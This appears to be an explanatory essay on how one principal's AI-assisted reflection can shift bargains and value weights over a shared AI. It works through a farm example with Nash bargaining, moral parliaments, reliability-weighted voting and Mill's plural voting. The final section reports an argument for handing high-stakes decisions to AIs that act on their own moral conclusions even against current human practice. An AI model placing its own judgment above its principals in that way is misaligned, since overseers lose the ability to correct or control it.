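# Unequal access to AI-assisted reflection and the reweighting of principals' values

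## Shared AI targets, weights and reflection

An AI system can serve several people with different values if they have agreed how much each person's values count. Suppose two sisters, Ann and Bea, own farmland and have an AI run it. Ann cares mostly about the income from livestock, while Bea would like the land to go back to woodland. They agree that the AI should count their aims equally. Ann then spends several months going through her values with a strong AI adviser. Bea, who has a job and two small children, has no adviser. Ann comes to a different view of what the land is for and asks to renegotiate their agreement.

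Does Bea have to accept Ann's new position in place of her old one? Should Ann's position now count for more than Bea's because Ann has thought hard about hers and Bea hasn't? The same situation could arise among companies or governments that share a system, with much higher stakes.

### Principals, weights and the shared target

A *principal* is a person or group whose values a shared AI is supposed to serve. In *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017), the principals are individuals, companies or states that jointly build or buy an agent to act for them. The *shared target* is the combined aim the AI pursues for all its principals, and a principal's *weight* is how much her values count in that target. *Renegotiation* means reopening the target, the weights or both after something has changed.

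Weights could depend on who paid for the system, how many people a group contains, or who could most easily refuse an agreement. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, start from the idea that an AI should act on the agreement that people with different values would reach under fair conditions. Because working out that agreement for every decision would take too many resources, they suggest several shortcuts, including one in which the parties bargain once over the weights and the AI uses them to calculate later decisions. They think equal weights are a reasonable default, though not the only possibility. Stored weights take few resources to use, but the AI keeps using them after the people behind them have changed their minds.

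### Three ways of combining values

The simplest method is a *weighted sum*. Let U₁ be how good an outcome is according to Ann, and U₂ how good it is according to Bea. The AI picks the outcome with the largest w₁U₁ + w₂U₂, where w₁ and w₂ are the weights. Suppose there are three plans for the land: all livestock, half and half, or all woodland. Ann values them at 1, 0.7 and 0, and Bea at 0, 0.7 and 1. With equal weights the plans score 0.5, 0.7 and 0.5, so the AI picks half and half. With weights of 0.8 for Ann and 0.2 for Bea, they score 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2, so the AI picks all livestock and Bea gets no woodland.

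Much of the support for this method comes from a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no change can improve it for one principal without making it worse for another. As Critch and Russell explain the theorem, when the principals agree on each policy's probable outcomes, a Pareto-optimal policy is one that maximises some fixed weighted sum of their utilities.

The condition about beliefs matters. Critch and Russell imagine Alice and Bob, who have a robot to divide a cake they are about to receive. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Splitting the cake is worth 20 to each of them. Giving all of it to whoever guessed the colour correctly is worth an expected 27 to each, given their own beliefs, but a robot that sticks to fixed weights after seeing the cake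 can't carry out that deal. Their general result is that the weights should move over time towards the principal whose beliefs better predicted what the agent observed. This is a respectable reason for weights to shift after a bargain, but it covers only predictions, and no observation will settle a question of value such as whether woodland matters for its own sake.

A weighted sum also needs the two scales to be comparable. If Ann feels twice as strongly about everything after her reflection, and her numbers double, her influence on the sum doubles even though w₁ stays the same.

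The *Nash bargaining solution* avoids this. It is the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains over having no agreement, (u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂). Here u₁ and u₂ are what the parties get from the agreement, and d₁ and d₂, the *disagreement point*, are what they get without one. Doubling all of Ann's numbers doubles every product, so the same agreement still has the largest. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) gives the example of Bill and Jack, who can swap belongings but have no money. In the solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 on his scale and Jack gains 5 on his, for a product of 60, and no other swap gives a larger product.

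Nash assumed that the bargainers are equally skilled and that each fully knows the other's preferences. Both assumptions look doubtful after Ann's months with her adviser, because she may have become the better bargainer and Bea knows only what Ann used to want.

The original formula treats the parties alike. To give them unequal weights, one raises each gain to the power of its owner's weight:

(u₁ − d₁)^w₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^w₂

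Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, point out that this is equivalent to maximising a weighted sum of the logarithms of the gains. The values for the three farm plans are theirs, and with both disagreement points at zero they find that the compromise wins for any weight between 0.3 and 0.7. Outside that range the two methods give different results. With weights of 0.8 for Ann and 0.2 for Bea, the weighted sum without logarithms gave Ann everything. The Nash formula instead gives a lottery with a one-in-three chance of all livestock and a two-in-three chance of half and half, because a plan that leaves Bea with no gain has a product of zero.

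The outcome then depends heavily on the disagreement point, which is what each party would have without an agreement. A party who gains little over that point by agreeing is in the stronger position. When Ann asks to reopen the terms, somebody has to decide what happens if the new talks fail. If the old agreement stands, Bea can refuse to change it, but if it lapses, she may have to make concessions just to keep the AI running. The scope of the talks matters too, since the sisters may have traded across two issues, with Ann getting her way on livestock and Bea on public footpaths. A change of mind about one issue can then upset the bargain on both.

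The third method, the *moral parliament*, is a procedure with no single formula. Delegates of different moral views bargain and vote, with seats in proportion to each view's weight. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops a version of this idea, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in 2006. In this version, delegates first negotiate, and can trade votes on one motion for votes on another or propose new compromise options. They then vote, believing that a lottery will decide the result and that each option's chance of winning equals its share of the vote. Because even a few votes carry some chance of winning, a large bloc has reason to bargain with a small one. Unknown to the delegates, the option with the most votes actually wins, so an option that almost nobody supported can't win by chance.

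In Newberry and Ord's example, a woman called Kira is choosing dinner. Forty delegates hold that only human welfare counts, and favour pork pie. Thirty care about vertebrates but not clams, and favour linguine with clams. Ten care about all animals and favour lentil curry, and twenty object only to pork. Newberry and Ord think the curry would most plausibly win after bargaining because no one strongly objects to it, although few delegates would put it first. They admit the example isn't detailed enough to prove this.

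The parliament has a known defect, which is that its votes can cycle. With three equal blocs and three options, A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A. Whoever chooses which pair of options to put to a fresh vote can then choose the winner, which is a problem for an agreement that principals may ask to reopen. Newberry and Ord leave open when a parliament should meet and when it should repeal its own decisions.

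They were also writing about one person who is unsure which moral theory is right, as were Greaves and Cotton-Barratt. The weights in both papers are that person's credences, meaning how probable she finds each theory. Using either method for several people means replacing the credences with agreed weights. When one person thinks again and finds a theory more convincing, that theory rightly gets more seats. But when Ann thinks again as one of several people, she changes what her delegates stand for, and the one-person version doesn't help decide whether she should also get more of them.

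### What reflection with an AI consists of

*AI-assisted reflection* is thinking through one's own values with an AI that questions, informs or argues. This requires *reflective resources*, meaning time, information, skill and access to a capable AI. A *reflected view* is a position held after such reflection, and an *unreflected view* is one held without it. Neither term implies that the position is correct. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) makes a similar distinction between ordinary polls, which collect instinctive opinions, and deliberative polls, which collect reflective ones.

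Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, built a deliberately restrained version. Participants talked with a chatbot for seven minutes about a public policy, such as work requirements for Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. The chatbot's instructions were to help each person state her view and her main reason for it, separate what she knew from what she assumed, and consider how someone on the other side might reason. It could ask her to explain step by step how the policy would work in practice. It was not to praise or criticise her position, try to make her less extreme, or suggest that changing her mind would be progress. Its replies were two or three sentences long.

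An AI can also argue against the user's view. Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, describe CONSIDER, a prototype for topics like abortion and war. One AI agent draws out the user's belief, her reasons for it and how strongly she holds it, then writes a summary for her to confirm or correct. A second agent constructs an opposing set of values. Using a separate agent for this is meant to keep the opposing view from merely inverting the user's phrasing. A third agent argues from those opposing values, and the session ends with an analysis of the conversation.

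Neither tool is much like months with a strong adviser. But between them they cover most of what such an adviser would do.

### What reflection can change

Ann's request could rest on any of three kinds of change, and Bea has reason to treat them differently.

Ann may have changed her *beliefs about facts*. Perhaps she always wanted a clean stream and has learned that the cattle are fouling it. She can show Bea the measurements, and if Bea is persuaded, the sisters may be able to fix the plan without discussing weights.

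Or she may have changed her *beliefs about what her values imply*. Ann has held for years that nobody should make animals suffer for a small profit, and the adviser asks her how that fits with the pig shed. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues describe artificial moral advisors as tools for reasoning more carefully in this way, from one's own stated principles. Bea can partly check this sort of change by asking whether the conclusion follows from what Ann said before.

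The hardest case is a change in the values themselves. Ann used to think that land was for people, and now thinks that a wood has worth whether or not anyone uses it. She can give reasons, but she has no measurement to show, and her new view doesn't follow from an earlier principle. Some AI systems could push such changes in a particular direction. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) concerns language models set up to argue consistently from utilitarianism, which judges acts by the welfare they produce, or from deontology, which judges them by duties and prohibitions. A shift in someone's moral inclinations that soon fades is hard to distinguish from compliance, in which she changes her answers but privately keeps her old attitude.

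In practice the three kinds are mixed, and Ann may not know which one she has undergone. CONSIDER's arguing agent tries to tell them apart during the conversation by asking whether a disagreement is about what causes what or about which commitment should come first. Even then, someone who moves from 7 to 4 on a scale of opinion about immigration may not have reconsidered. As Hohnen-Ford and colleagues note, she may be tired, or deferring to a machine that sounds authoritative. They also worry about *belief offloading*, where a person who keeps hearing an AI put her values into words gradually hands the reasoning over to it. Li and colleagues decline to count a change of belief as good or bad in itself, which seems the right starting point for Bea too.

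### Replacing a view and reweighting it

Suppose Bea is satisfied that Ann's change is real. Two separate questions remain.

One question is whether the revised view should replace the old one at the same weight. In the weighted sum, this means going from 0.5U₁ + 0.5U₂ to 0.5U₁′ + 0.5U₂, where U₁′ stands for Ann's new values. Similarly, a voter who changes her mind between elections still has one vote. Bea might object even to this, because she made concessions to Ann when Ann wanted livestock and might not have made them if Ann had already held her new values.

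The other question is whether the revised view should get more weight than other people's unrevised views, so that the target becomes, for instance, 0.6U₁′ + 0.4U₂. Here Ann is asking for more weight at Bea's expense because of how she arrived at her view.

Ann could make either request without the other. She might finish her months of reflection believing what she believed before. She would then have no new view to substitute, but she could still ask for more weight on the ground that her view has now stood up to questioning and Bea's hasn't. Or her view might change, and she might ask only that the new one replace the old, thinking it improper to ask for more weight.

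Hardly anyone has written about this exact situation, but work in bargaining theory, democratic theory and AI alignment suggests five positions. The first gives reflected views more weight, on the ground that they are more likely to be right or more truly their owner's. The second keeps weights independent of reflection, so Ann's new view counts exactly as much as her old one did. The third delays any reweighting until everyone has had comparable resources for reflection, which for Bea would mean an adviser and some childcare. The fourth is that if the sisters agreed at the outset on a rule for what happens when one of them changes her mind, they should now follow it. The fifth is that the AI could try to infer what both sisters would conclude after good reflection and aim at that, regardless of which of them has reflected so far.

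## How revising first changes a bargain when weights stay fixed

Suppose Ann asks only that her new values replace her old ones at the same weight, and Bea agrees. This can still change the outcome substantially, because a bargain depends on what each party cares about when they make it.

### A bargain over two issues

The sisters have to settle how to use the grazing land (issue X) and how much of the farm to open to public footpaths (issue Y). On each issue they can choose any point from 0 (entirely Bea's way) to 1 (entirely Ann's way). Each sister divides 10 points of concern between the two issues. A deal's value to her is her points on each issue multiplied by how far she gets her way on it, added across both issues. Having no deal is worth 0 to both. Their weights stay equal throughout, so the Nash solution is the deal with the largest product of Ann's value and Bea's.

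Both sisters start with 5 points on each issue, or (5, 5). Whatever they agree on, the two values add up to 10, and two numbers that add up to 10 have their largest product when both are 5. Meeting halfway on both issues achieves this, and so does giving Ann her way on X and Bea hers on Y. At this stage neither sister minds which of these deals they choose, so suppose they meet halfway.

Ann then reflects and decides that the grazing land matters far more to her than who walks across it. Her concerns move to (8, 2), while Bea's stay at (5, 5). Meeting halfway would still give each of them 5, for a product of 25, but they can now do better because Ann would give up a lot of Y for a little of X, while Bea would swap them one for one. If Ann gets a share x of her way on X and nothing on Y, the product is 8x × (10 − 5x), which rises until x = 1, where it reaches 40. Also giving Ann a share y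 of her way on Y makes the product (8 + 2y) × (5 − 5y), which falls as y rises from 0. So the solution gives Ann all of X and Bea all of Y, which is worth 8 to Ann and 5 to Bea.

Negotiators call this kind of exchange *logrolling*, which means conceding on issues one values less to gain on issues one values more. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025), which trains AI agents to negotiate, gives an example with three books, a hat and two balls. One agent values each book and each ball at 2 and the hat at nothing. Its partner values the hat at 6, each ball at 2 and the books at nothing. The first agent can take the books and its partner the hat without either giving up anything it values, which leaves only the balls to bargain over.

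Judged by her own values, Bea has lost nothing. She can't fall below 5 in this set-up, whatever Ann's concerns become. A coin toss between deciding everything Ann's way and deciding everything Bea's way would be worth 5 to each of them, and with two parties the Nash solution never leaves either worse off than that coin toss. But this guarantee covers only the values Bea has when she bargains.

### When Bea reflects later

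Some months after the new deal, Bea gets time to think. If she also comes to (8, 2), still wanting the opposite of what Ann wants on the grazing land, the deal is worth only 2 to her, because she got her way on the issue she now cares little about. If the sisters had bargained after both had reflected, their values would again have added up to 10 and each would have had 5. Because Ann reflected first, she has 3 points more than that and Bea has 3 fewer.

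If Bea's values become (2, 8) instead, the existing deal is worth 8 to her. They would have reached the same deal by waiting, so Ann's early start did not leave Bea worse off.

| Ann's concerns (X, Y) | Bea's concerns (X, Y) | Nash solution | Worth to Ann | Worth to Bea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | (5, 5) | halfway on both | 5 | 5 |
| (8, 2) | (5, 5) | Ann gets X, Bea gets Y | 8 | 5 |
| (8, 2) | (8, 2) | halfway on both | 5 | 5 |
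| (8, 2) | (2, 8) | Ann gets X, Bea gets Y | 8 | 8 |

So when Ann goes first, Bea loses 3 points if reflection leads both sisters to prize the same thing, and nothing if it leads them to prize different things. Sisters who prize different things also have more to gain from trading with each other. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from a research organisation that studies how advanced AI could affect the long-term future, makes a similar point about moral views. In its example, Annie and Bob both prize worship but worship different gods, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie and Bob have more similar values, but each probably has more to gain by trading with Claudia, because no single act can worship both gods.

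Two people can care most about the same issue and still disagree about it. Suppose Bea comes to (8, 2) and also comes round to Ann's view of the grazing land. The deal then gives Bea everything she wants, worth 10, and it's Ann who has conceded more than she needed to. If Ann had waited, Bea would have conceded the grazing land for nothing in return, they could have split the footpaths, and each would have had 9, whereas Ann now has 8. Ord (2015), in *Moral Trade*, describes this risk as a problem of *counterfactual trust*. In one of his examples, Victoria, a vegetarian, gives 1% of her income to fight poverty, and in return Paul stops eating meat. She has to trust that he wouldn't have stopped anyway. As Ord notes, even Paul can't be sure of that, and it gets harder to judge the further ahead they look.

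London and Mohseni's *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) is the closest formal work. It describes an arborist and a baker who both claim a rare orange. Each thinks the only peaceful option is to cut it in half, until they reflect and find that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. In the paper's model, two parties first bargain over a single resource and then discover that it has two parts, which each may weight differently. London and Mohseni prove that the expected Nash payoff rises for both. The gain is largest when the parties' weights turn out to be opposite and disappears when they are the same.

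This is good news about reflection in general, but it helps Bea less than it may seem to. The parties in the model learn both sets of weights before they strike the new bargain, whereas Bea bargains with her old ones. London and Mohseni also consider changes that clarify commitments people already hold, and Ann's changes may go deeper. Their proof relies on a wider range of possible deals never hurting either party under the Nash solution, which isn't true in general. The result seems to hold on average for parties in symmetrical positions, though one of them can still lose in a particular case.

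If both sisters expect to end up caring most about the grazing land, whoever revises her values first can have 8 and leave the other with 2. This also gives each sister a reason to reflect quickly, and perhaps carelessly, when both would do better to take their time. The worry about timing is plausible, since guided reflection in Li and colleagues' experiment seems to have led people to change their opinions sooner.

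### Setting the agenda

The person who has reflected is likely to be the one who asks for new talks, so she may also decide what they cover. Suppose the sisters had to settle X and Y in separate negotiations, with no trading across the two issues. They would meet halfway on each, and Ann's reflection would change nothing, because she gains only if the issues are negotiated together. Separate talks would protect Bea if her values later become (8, 2), but if they become (2, 8), both sisters would get 5 when they could have had 8.

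Ann might also get to make the offer. Suppose the old halfway deal, worth 5 to each sister, stays in force until both agree to replace it. If they bargain evenly from there, the Nash solution gives Ann about 81% of her way on X and Bea all of Y, worth 6.5 to Ann and about 5.9 to Bea. If Ann can instead make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, she can ask for all of X and leave Bea with 5, or slightly more to make sure Bea accepts, and so keep nearly the whole gain.

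A proposer can often influence what the other side learns before answering. *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (2023) analyses a bargain in which one player makes a proposal that the other can only accept or refuse, but the proposer can first arrange a test that informs them both. Even a simple test with two possible results makes the power to propose more valuable, provided the players want different enough things. In that model, both players start out equally well informed about what would suit the player with the veto, whereas Ann has months of conversations to draw on and could show Bea only the arguments that make footpaths seem important.

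### Buying what someone will come to want

Ann can benefit from reflection even if her own values don't change. Suppose that after months with the adviser she is still at (5, 5), but she now expects Bea to move to (8, 2) once Bea has time to think. Ann proposes a swap in which she gets X and Bea gets Y. This is worth 5 to each, the same as meeting halfway, so Bea has no reason to refuse.

Bea then reflects, comes to (8, 2) as Ann expected, and wants the grazing land back. The swap is worth 5 to Ann and 2 to Bea, and it stands unless both agree to change it. From that starting point, the Nash solution gives Ann all of Y and three-eighths of her way on X, which is worth about 6.9 to Ann and 5 to Bea. If they had bargained for the first time at this point, Bea would have had all of X and Ann all of Y, worth 8 to Bea and 5 to Ann. Ann does better with the earlier swap because she gave up little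 for the grazing land, in which she had no special interest, and got more in return for giving most of it back.

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes a similar case in Russia in the 1990s. The government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth, and these initial shares were equal, like the sisters' weights. But most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold almost at once for trivial sums, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich.

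In some bargaining models, only one side knows the other's priorities. In *Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines* (2011), one agent knows exactly what kind of opponent it faces, while the other has to revise its guesses during the talks. Both agents know their own priorities, though, whereas Ann may have a better idea than Bea does of what Bea will want. Critch and Russell's result on shifting weights assumes that the principals know one another's beliefs and have already adjusted to them. That assumption fails if Ann keeps her forecast to herself. London and Mohseni also assume common knowledge, and say that relaxing the assumption may weaken the gains for both sides.

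How good such forecasts could be is an open question. Ann might simply assume that whatever persuaded her will persuade Bea, and be wrong.

### Attitudes to risk

Reflection can also change how much risk someone will accept. In Rasmusen's *Back to Bargaining Basics* (2020), a tougher demand may get a bargainer more, but it always raises the chance that the talks collapse. Someone who minds that risk more therefore demands less and ends up with a smaller share.

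Suppose the sisters have 10 units of profit to divide, and each gets nothing if they fail to agree. At first both are risk-averse and value an amount m at √m. The Nash solution, which maximizes the product of their values, gives them 5 each. After reflecting, Ann becomes risk-neutral and values m at m. If Ann gets m, the product is now m × √(10 − m), which is largest when she gets about 6.7 and Bea gets about 3.3. If the sisters had the same attitude to risk, a weighted Nash formula would produce this division with weights of two-thirds for Ann and one-third for Bea, but the AI's records would still show equal weights.

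Economists have qualified this result in ways that matter for a shared AI. Roth and Rothblum (1982) showed in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* that risk aversion is a disadvantage when people bargain over outcomes that are certain, but can get a player better terms when an agreement might leave her worse off than no agreement. A cautious Bea could therefore do well in talks about a plan that might ruin the farm. Rausser and Simon (2016) argue in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion* that the usual link between risk aversion and worse terms is fragile even without such a risk, and no longer holds when one bargainer is more risk-averse than the other almost, but not quite, everywhere. So it would be a mistake to assume that the bolder sister always wins or that reflection always makes people bolder.

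### What happens without a deal

The disagreement point can move as well. In the earlier bargain, both sisters have concerns of (5, 5) and failing to reach a deal is worth 0 to each. Ann now finds that, with her adviser's help, she could manage part of the land on her own, which would be worth 3 to her. She keeps those 3 points and the sisters split the other 7 equally, so Ann gets 6.5 and Bea 3.5. A change of values could have the same effect. If Ann comes to love woodland, she may worry less about the talks failing, because trees would grow back on the neglected farm.

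The old deal often determines what happens if new talks fail, and this can hurt Bea twice. If she reflects and comes to (8, 2), every change that would help her now hurts Ann. If the old deal stands by default, Ann can refuse to reopen it, and Bea stays at 2. If it lapsed instead, leaving both sisters with nothing until they agreed again, the next Nash solution would give each of them 5.

People who foresee this may refuse to concede anything. *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (2025) models two players who repeatedly divide something, starting each time from the last division they agreed on. Either can commit to a demand at a small cost, and incompatible commitments leave both with nothing for that period. If the players are patient and the cost of committing is low, there are equilibria in which they commit to fair shares in almost every period. When past agreements have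 no effect on the starting point, players who commit at all demand everything.

That is mildly encouraging for principals who will bargain repeatedly. However, these players know what they are dividing and continue to want it. Bea doesn't know what her future priorities will be, so she can't guard the grazing land for her future self.

### Whether an early deal is unfair to Bea

Bea accepted the deal willingly. If she later revises her values to (8, 2) and says she would never have agreed to the deal, has Ann treated her unfairly?

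Forethought's essay on early agreements distinguishes two kinds of regret. Someone who insures a house that never burns down may wish she had kept the money, but she has no complaint about the contract. Her regret is different if she becomes wiser and sees that her reasoning was bad at the time, however things turned out. Society doesn't let children take on debt or sign long employment contracts, partly because they may not understand what they are giving up.

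Bea's case seems to have something of both. Suppose that, when she signed, she was equally likely to end up at (8, 2) or (2, 8). Her expected concern for each issue was then 5, which matched her values at the time. This satisfies London and Mohseni's condition for reasonable expectations about reflection. By her later values, the early deal was worth 2 or 8 to her, an average of 5. Waiting until both had reflected would have given her 5 or 8, an average of 6.5. Ann got 8 for certain from the early deal and would also have averaged 6.5 by waiting. So although Bea made no mistake about her own values, the early deal moved an average of 1.5 points from her to Ann, because Bea didn't see that delay was worth something. These figures leave out any losses from waiting, which could be large if the farm stands idle in the meantime.

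A serious argument for early deals is that some only work while nobody knows how things will turn out. Forethought imagines the United States and China each controlling 10 units of resources, with an even chance that either will end up with 10,000 and the other with 1. If each side cares about the order of magnitude of its resources, the gamble is worth no more to it than a guaranteed 100 units. An agreement to split the resources would guarantee each side 5,000, but a side that has already won has no reason to sign one.

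But that argument depends on shared uncertainty, and Ann has already resolved hers. She is more like someone who buys insurance after seeing the lightning strike. The argument supports an agreement the sisters make before either of them reflects, but gives much less support to one that Ann proposes afterwards.

A later change of mind can't by itself make a deal unfair, or no agreement would survive anyone's reflection, including Ann's. Ord notes that moral trade is only guaranteed to make things better according to the views of the people trading, and nobody held Bea's later view when she signed. What Ann knew matters more. If Ann had no idea where Bea's thinking would lead, Bea made a bad bet that Ann didn't set up. If Ann expected Bea to come to (8, 2), kept quiet and hurried the signing, she took advantage of her sister, even though Bea found every term acceptable that day.

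Some safeguards don't require proof of what Ann knew. Forethought suggests testing whether people understand a deal before they enter it, letting an agreed future AI model void deals that were badly conceived when people made them, and capping how much anyone can sign away. If a cap stopped Bea from conceding more than three-quarters of the grazing land, the deal would be worth 6 to Ann and 6.25 to Bea when they made it. If Bea's values then changed to (8, 2), the deal would be worth 4 to her instead of 2. However, the cap would keep Ann from getting the last quarter even if Bea never came to care about it.

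They could also make the deal temporary. Victoria and Paul can each end theirs at any time, which protects Paul if his views change but leaves Victoria with little to rely on. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 was firmer. It provided for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories didn't know what the continent's resources would be worth to them. Forethought warns that whoever is stronger when a fixed term ends can demand a better deal, and that both sides may spend the term preparing for that. If Ann keeps her adviser and Bea still has none, the review could go worse for Bea than the original talks did.

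## The case for giving reflected views more weight

So far Ann has asked only to replace her old values with her new ones. She could also ask for her values to get more weight than Bea's, because she has examined hers and Bea hasn't. People often accept similar reasoning, though it may sound arrogant here. For example, if two equally qualified doctors disagree about a scan, most patients would rather trust the one who spent the afternoon studying it.

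### Weighting votes by reliability

Philosophers dispute whether questions of value have right answers, and later parts of this report depend on that question. If the sisters' disagreement does have a right answer, and reflection makes a person more likely to find it, then a group that wants to be right should give more weight to the members who have reflected. A theorem from the 1980s gives exactly how much more.

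Let p be the probability that a voter picks the better of two options. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, show that the group has the best chance of being right if each vote has a weight proportional to

log(p / (1 − p))

which is the logarithm of the odds that the voter is right. Nitzan and Paroush had published the same result two years earlier. It holds when the voters judge independently of one another and when, before anyone votes, either option is equally likely to be the better one.

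Say the sisters have a brother, Carl, who also owns part of the farm, and the three of them vote on a question with two possible answers. Ann has reflected and has a p of 0.8, while Bea and Carl haven't and have a p of 0.6 each. With natural logarithms, Ann's weight is 1.386 and the others have 0.405 each. Bea and Carl together have about 0.81, so Ann's vote decides the outcome even when both of them vote against her. The group is therefore right 80% of the time, compared with 74.4% under majority rule.

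The reason for using odds is easiest to see when Ann votes yes and the other two vote no. Ann's vote is four times as likely if yes is right as if no is right. Each of the other votes is 1.5 times as likely if no is right, so together they favour no by a factor of 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25. Four is more than 2.25, so yes is still more likely to be right, with a probability of 64%. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the group can add weights instead.

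Ann shouldn't always get her way, though. If reflection has only brought her probability of being right to 0.65, her weight is 0.619 and the other two can outvote her. The majority should then decide, and it will be right 67.2% of the time. Ann's view should override the other two only when her probability of being right is above about 0.69.

| Ann's p | Right if Ann decides alone | Right under majority rule |
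|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 60% |
| 0.65 | 65% | 67.2% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 74.4% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 79.2% |

Less reliable voters can still be useful. Shapley and Grofman give the example of five people with competences of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. Either of the top two alone would be right 90% of the time, and a simple majority of all five would be right 87.7% of the time. With the best weights, the top two decide when they agree and the other three break the tie when they don't, which makes the group right 92.7% of the time.

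The advantage of weighting also shrinks as groups grow. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026), which reviews this literature, notes that majority rule approaches perfect accuracy as a group grows if voters are independent and their average competence is above one half. With seventeen independent voters who each have a p of 0.6, the majority is right about 80% of the time, as often as Ann. So the argument for letting one reflected person override the rest is strongest in small groups, such as a family or a few governments sharing a system.

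### From votes to shares of a target

With only two voters, the rule requires that the one with the higher p settle every disagreement, however small the gap. If Ann's p is 0.61 and Bea's is 0.60, Bea never has enough weight to change the result, and few people would want to run a farm this way.

But the theorem is about choosing one of two answers, and a shared target can give something to both sides. If Ann has a p of 0.8 and Bea has 0.6, and they disagree, the odds are 4 to 1.5 that Ann is right, or about 73%. The sisters could treat that figure the way Newberry and Ord's moral parliament treats one person's credence in a moral theory, and give Ann's view 73% of the seats and Bea's 27%. This would answer the question the one-person parliament left open, because Ann would get more seats on the grounds that her reflection is evidence that she is right.

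It would also make the extra weight temporary. Shapley and Grofman point out that a voter's log-odds weight depends only on her own competence. If Bea reflects later and also reaches 0.8, the sisters' weights will be equal again without Ann's being reduced.

### Mill's extra votes

The best-known political version of this idea is much older and comes from John Stuart Mill. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he held that everyone with an interest in a decision should have a voice, but that not everyone's voice should be equal. He imagined two people with a joint interest who disagree, one of them wiser than the other. One of them has to give way. Mill asked whether, if that is an injustice, it is worse for the person with better judgement to yield or for the other person to do so.

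John Stuart Mill proposed *plural voting*, in which everyone has at least one vote and better-educated people have more. He suggested giving extra votes to university graduates, members of the professions, and people who had done certain kinds of skilled or managerial work for perhaps three years. He opposed awarding them for property, which he thought was a very poor guide to merit. Under his proposal, anyone, however poor, could earn them by passing a voluntary examination.

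Mill's own conditions would rule out extra weight for Ann, although his proposal seems to support her strongly. He thought it was impossible to tell which of two individuals is wiser, and that only large groups could be compared with any accuracy. He also insisted that the people with extra votes must never be able to outvote everyone else, and in a family of two, one extra vote would let its holder do that. The proposal fits better where the principals are large populations. Even there, a population that has reflected more would need a cap on its weight, since a weighted sum can leave the other side with nothing, as it did for Bea at 0.8 to 0.2.

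Turner (2024), in *What justifies electoral voice?*, asks why Mill gave the least competent voters any vote, given that he wanted votes to produce good government. Turner argues that, for Mill, voting serves two purposes. Voters inform the legislature of their interests and point of view, which takes no special competence, and they express a judgement about the common good, which does. Everyone needs a vote for the first purpose, but only the second can justify giving some people extra votes.

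This distinction applies to the farm. Bea is the authority on how tired she is and how much she needs the income, however much Ann reflects. But the sisters also disagree about what they owe to the pigs, and neither has that first-hand authority about the pigs' lives. Suppose that half of the target concerns the sisters' own lives, with equal weights, and the other half concerns what they owe to others, with weights of 0.73 for Ann and 0.27 for Bea. Ann's overall weight would then be about 0.61 and Bea's 0.39. That is a more moderate claim than 0.73, and probably the better one for Ann to make.

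Scholars disagree about whether Mill meant plural voting to last. *The Place of Plural Voting in Mill's Conception of Representative Government* (2015) argues, against several earlier interpreters, that he did not see it as temporary. In the *Considerations*, Mill says he would favour it even if equal voting worked as well as he could hope. But Turner notes that Mill conceded in his *Autobiography* that it might be unnecessary where everyone had a good enough education.

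The philosopher Jason Brennan drops Mill's guarantee that everybody gets a vote. In *Against Democracy* (2016), he argues that people subject to political power have a claim to its competent use. Brennan thinks citizens can object to elections decided by ignorant voters, much as a defendant could reasonably object to a verdict from jurors who had ignored the evidence. He is therefore open to *epistocracy*, or rule by the knowledgeable, which could include plural votes or a test for voters. He has also argued that people who would vote badly should not vote, because they "pollute the polls", a phrase Turner quotes.

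Ann could adapt Brennan's argument and say that she shouldn't have to live under a target half set by someone who has never examined the question. But Brennan worries mostly about ignorance of facts, such as what a policy would do. Bea may know as much as Ann about drainage and pig prices. If Bea lacks only months of conversation about the worth of woodland, Ann needs a further argument to show that Bea is incompetent in Brennan's sense.

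### Handing decisions to AIs that reflect

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026), a personal guest post written during a stay at Forethought, takes the idea further by giving the extra weight to the AI itself. It compares two kinds of AI that could take over most high-stakes decisions. It favours the kind that would do moral philosophy, change its priorities when it met a good argument, and act on its conclusions even where they differed greatly from current practice. The other kind would roughly mirror present human values, perhaps with the inconsistencies removed.

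One reason is that the answers to moral questions could matter a great deal. *Totalism* judges a population by its total welfare, so a vast number of barely happy people can be better than a smaller number of very happy ones. *Critical-level* theories count an extra life as an improvement only if its welfare is above some threshold. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that a critical-level theory's ideal world might have about 1% of the value that totalism says is possible. The totalist's ideal world might be actively bad by critical-level standards. If the stakes are this high and the questions have answers, relying on unexamined opinions seems reckless.

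The essay also appeals to history. Nearly every past society did things that now look monstrous, so it would be surprising if the present one were an exception. Bentham's Bulldog's example is the suffering of wild animals. Most people have never considered whether it matters, which is roughly Bea's position on woodland.

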